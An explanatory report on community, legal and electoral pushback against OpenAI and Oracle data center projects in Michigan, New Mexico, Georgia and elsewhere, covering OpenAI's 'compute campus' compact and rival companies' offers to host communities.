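The township board first delayed its decision and then granted the full tax break. Its outside lawyer, David Landry, said an existing legal agreement required this, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026). Landry also said the township had been in a weak position to refuse the data center because it had no industrial land, and under Michigan law a community that excludes a whole type of land use can lose in court.

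Opponents began raising money for a legal fight. In August, a resident and her attorney asked the Michigan State Tax Commission to intervene, arguing that the township had skipped crucial steps (Michigan Advance, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break*, 2026).

An Oracle co-chief executive later conceded part of the critics' case, saying the industry had mishandled community engagement on data centers (Blitchok, *Oracle exec says tech industry mishandled Saline Township data center rollout*, November 30, 2026). The admission matters because Oracle is a partner at several Stargate sites that OpenAI's compact apparently doesn't cover, but it came nearly six months after the groundbreaking.

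In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, the main dispute is about water. Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data center complex, there. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged state permits for wells that would supply the project with millions of gallons of water, saying the state had ignored its own public notice rules.

Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, also quoted Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer and local Republican candidate, who said drought had left farmers and ranchers worried about their water rights. They probably care more about how much water a campus takes in total than about the type of cooling it uses.

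### Critics of the name "compute campus"

Two critics told Sataua on November 6 that the new name was unlikely to change residents' minds. "You can't rename your way out of a problem," said Allen Adamson, a veteran brand strategist. He compared it to Facebook renaming itself Meta while remaining a social media company. Adamson also thought "campus" promised too much, because people associate the word with a university, while these buildings hold servers and power equipment.

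Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards. He expected the name to confuse people at first, but said that once they understood what a company wanted to build, they would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that used water and raised their energy costs.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company wanted its campuses to support "lasting local jobs and economic development beyond our facilities". Curi reports that some policymakers and consumer advocates also saw the name as a gimmick. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, said the company had chosen the name to "provoke that conversation".

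Adamson acknowledged that a new name can work when a company improves its product first, because customers then have a reason to reconsider. The compact could give them that reason, but only after OpenAI has built a campus under its terms. Until then, people who hear the new name will probably judge it by existing data centers, including the partner-owned Stargate sites.

Steinhauser's objection is harder to address by building a better campus. OpenAI can reduce a campus's water use and noise, and pay for its power lines, but a campus with several million square feet of servers will still be large. He could also be right about energy costs wherever new campuses push up market prices.

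### Distrust of company promises

Some community organizers had dismissed this kind of pledge before OpenAI published its own. *'It's impossible to build without them'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Sam Burleigh, who helped start Concerned Citizens of Montour County in rural Pennsylvania, calling technology companies' commitments "propaganda". The article appeared on October 22, two weeks before the compact, and covered promises by Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Burleigh's distrust could easily extend to OpenAI, which is also asking residents to accept promises it wrote itself.

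Blitchok reports that advocacy groups in Michigan expected a statewide moratorium from the incoming administration of Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson. A moratorium would go much further than anything in the compact, stopping new projects regardless of what their developers promised.

### Who saw value in OpenAI's offer

The compact's promises on training and apprenticeships give labor unions another reason to support OpenAI. But unions backed data center construction before November, so their support for it is not evidence that the compact persuaded them.

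The same is true of most official support for OpenAI's sites. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, spoke at the Saline groundbreaking in June. On October 15, Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh visited Cincinnati to promote the Pike County data center and a related energy investment (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

Burdette defended OpenAI's project partly because of a property tax agreement that would let Effingham County reduce, and perhaps eliminate, taxes on owner-occupied homes. The agreement predates the compact too. The whole county shares the tax revenue, while people who live nearby bear most of the noise and traffic, so a county government might welcome a campus that many of its residents oppose.

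### Elected officials in Congress and the states

Members of Congress had reasons to doubt voluntary promises. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a report on data center companies' answers to questions from her and fellow Democratic senators Richard Blumenthal and Chris Van Hollen. According to Curi, Warren found that major technology companies were not covering the full infrastructure costs of their data centers and were still seeking billions of dollars in tax breaks and using nondisclosure agreements.

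Although the report came out before the compact, it suggests what Democrats in Congress may ask about OpenAI's new terms, including what "full cost" means and whether OpenAI will keep asking for tax breaks. Curi wrote on November 5 that it was "far from clear" whether Democrats about to lead powerful committees would accept the industry's arguments.

President Trump, by contrast, had defended data centers in general in August, months before OpenAI made its offer. He said that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance to get a large one, "I would absolutely want it", because of the jobs and taxes.

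Several winning state candidates had called for a pause or for binding agreements with developers. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot* that Texas elected Clayton Tucker, who wants to help communities fight data center projects, as agriculture commissioner. He will be the first Democrat in that job in 40 years. As of November 6, Kansas and Alaska also seemed likely to elect governors who favored a moratorium until their states had new rules.

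These officials can draw on OpenAI's blueprint, which supports binding rules on costs and disclosure. The disagreement is mainly about timing. OpenAI wants to build while lawmakers write the rules, and supporters of a moratorium want the rules first.

### Sarah Friar's promise to keep investing

On November 6, the day after OpenAI published the compact, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company would keep investing in data centers to meet customer demand. She said "the demand for AI is real" and called disputing that "a losing argument". She did not expect the election to change OpenAI's plans drastically.

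Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Hears Voters’ Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers, Vows to Build More*, took this as a sign that OpenAI was ignoring the election. He thought Friar put corporate customers ahead of voters and treated the backlash as a messaging problem. He pointed to her remark that OpenAI would build relationships with communities "so we can get the compute we need".

That remark makes community relations sound like a means to an end, but Friar also said that if the midterms brought more attention to data centers and communities, OpenAI would keep working to build trust. Around the time of the election, a headline in the Effingham Herald similarly reported her as saying that the Georgia project must earn residents' trust.

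Friar's statements don't contradict the compact, which sets terms for building more campuses and includes no reported promise to build fewer. Landymore's criticism is stronger when applied to what OpenAI concluded from the vote. People in a town that doesn't want a data center can still want AI, and many who voted for limits may use ChatGPT. Friar's argument is a reason for OpenAI to want more computing power, but it doesn't show why any particular town should host it.

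### What other companies offered

Curi's article of November 5 reports that the data center industry was offering cash, environmental concessions and labor protections, and that the largest developers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, had begun proposing these before the election.

In October, Amazon announced a "Data Center Commitment" that promised cleaner backup diesel generators and more information about its data centers' energy and water use, according to *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Levy and Huamani, 2026). Amazon also said it had stopped requiring government officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, as Microsoft and Google had already done.

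OpenAI was therefore following its competitors on that subject. The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because Warren's report from the same month found that companies were still using the agreements. Both accounts could be accurate if companies no longer require officials to sign but still ask them to, or if they still use the agreements with landowners and contractors.

Dropping nondisclosure agreements also doesn't guarantee that residents will know who wants to build near them. Critics and some developers told Levy and Huamani that technology companies often hide behind a code name while another developer deals with the local government. Anita Verma-Lallian, who develops data center projects in Arizona, said the practice "raises people's suspicion". A company could honor a ban on such agreements and still keep its name out of the first public meetings.

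Companies are also competing on how much money they offer communities. Amazon has set aside $1 billion over five years for communities with data centers. OpenAI's $80 million for Effingham County covers a single site but has to last for the life of the campus. In Louisiana, some teachers received $50,000 bonuses after Meta built a large data center, and Curi expects more payments of this kind. Elsewhere, companies have discussed paying dividends to residents.

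Devi Thomas, who leads Google's community development work, told Levy and Huamani that she wouldn't call the opposition a "backlash", but said early public consultation was increasingly important. Google made its offer to Wyoming two days after the vote.

Curi reports that many investors and analysts expected the election to slow data center construction but not stop it. Analysts estimated that about 60% of the US capacity planned for 2028 was at risk of delay.
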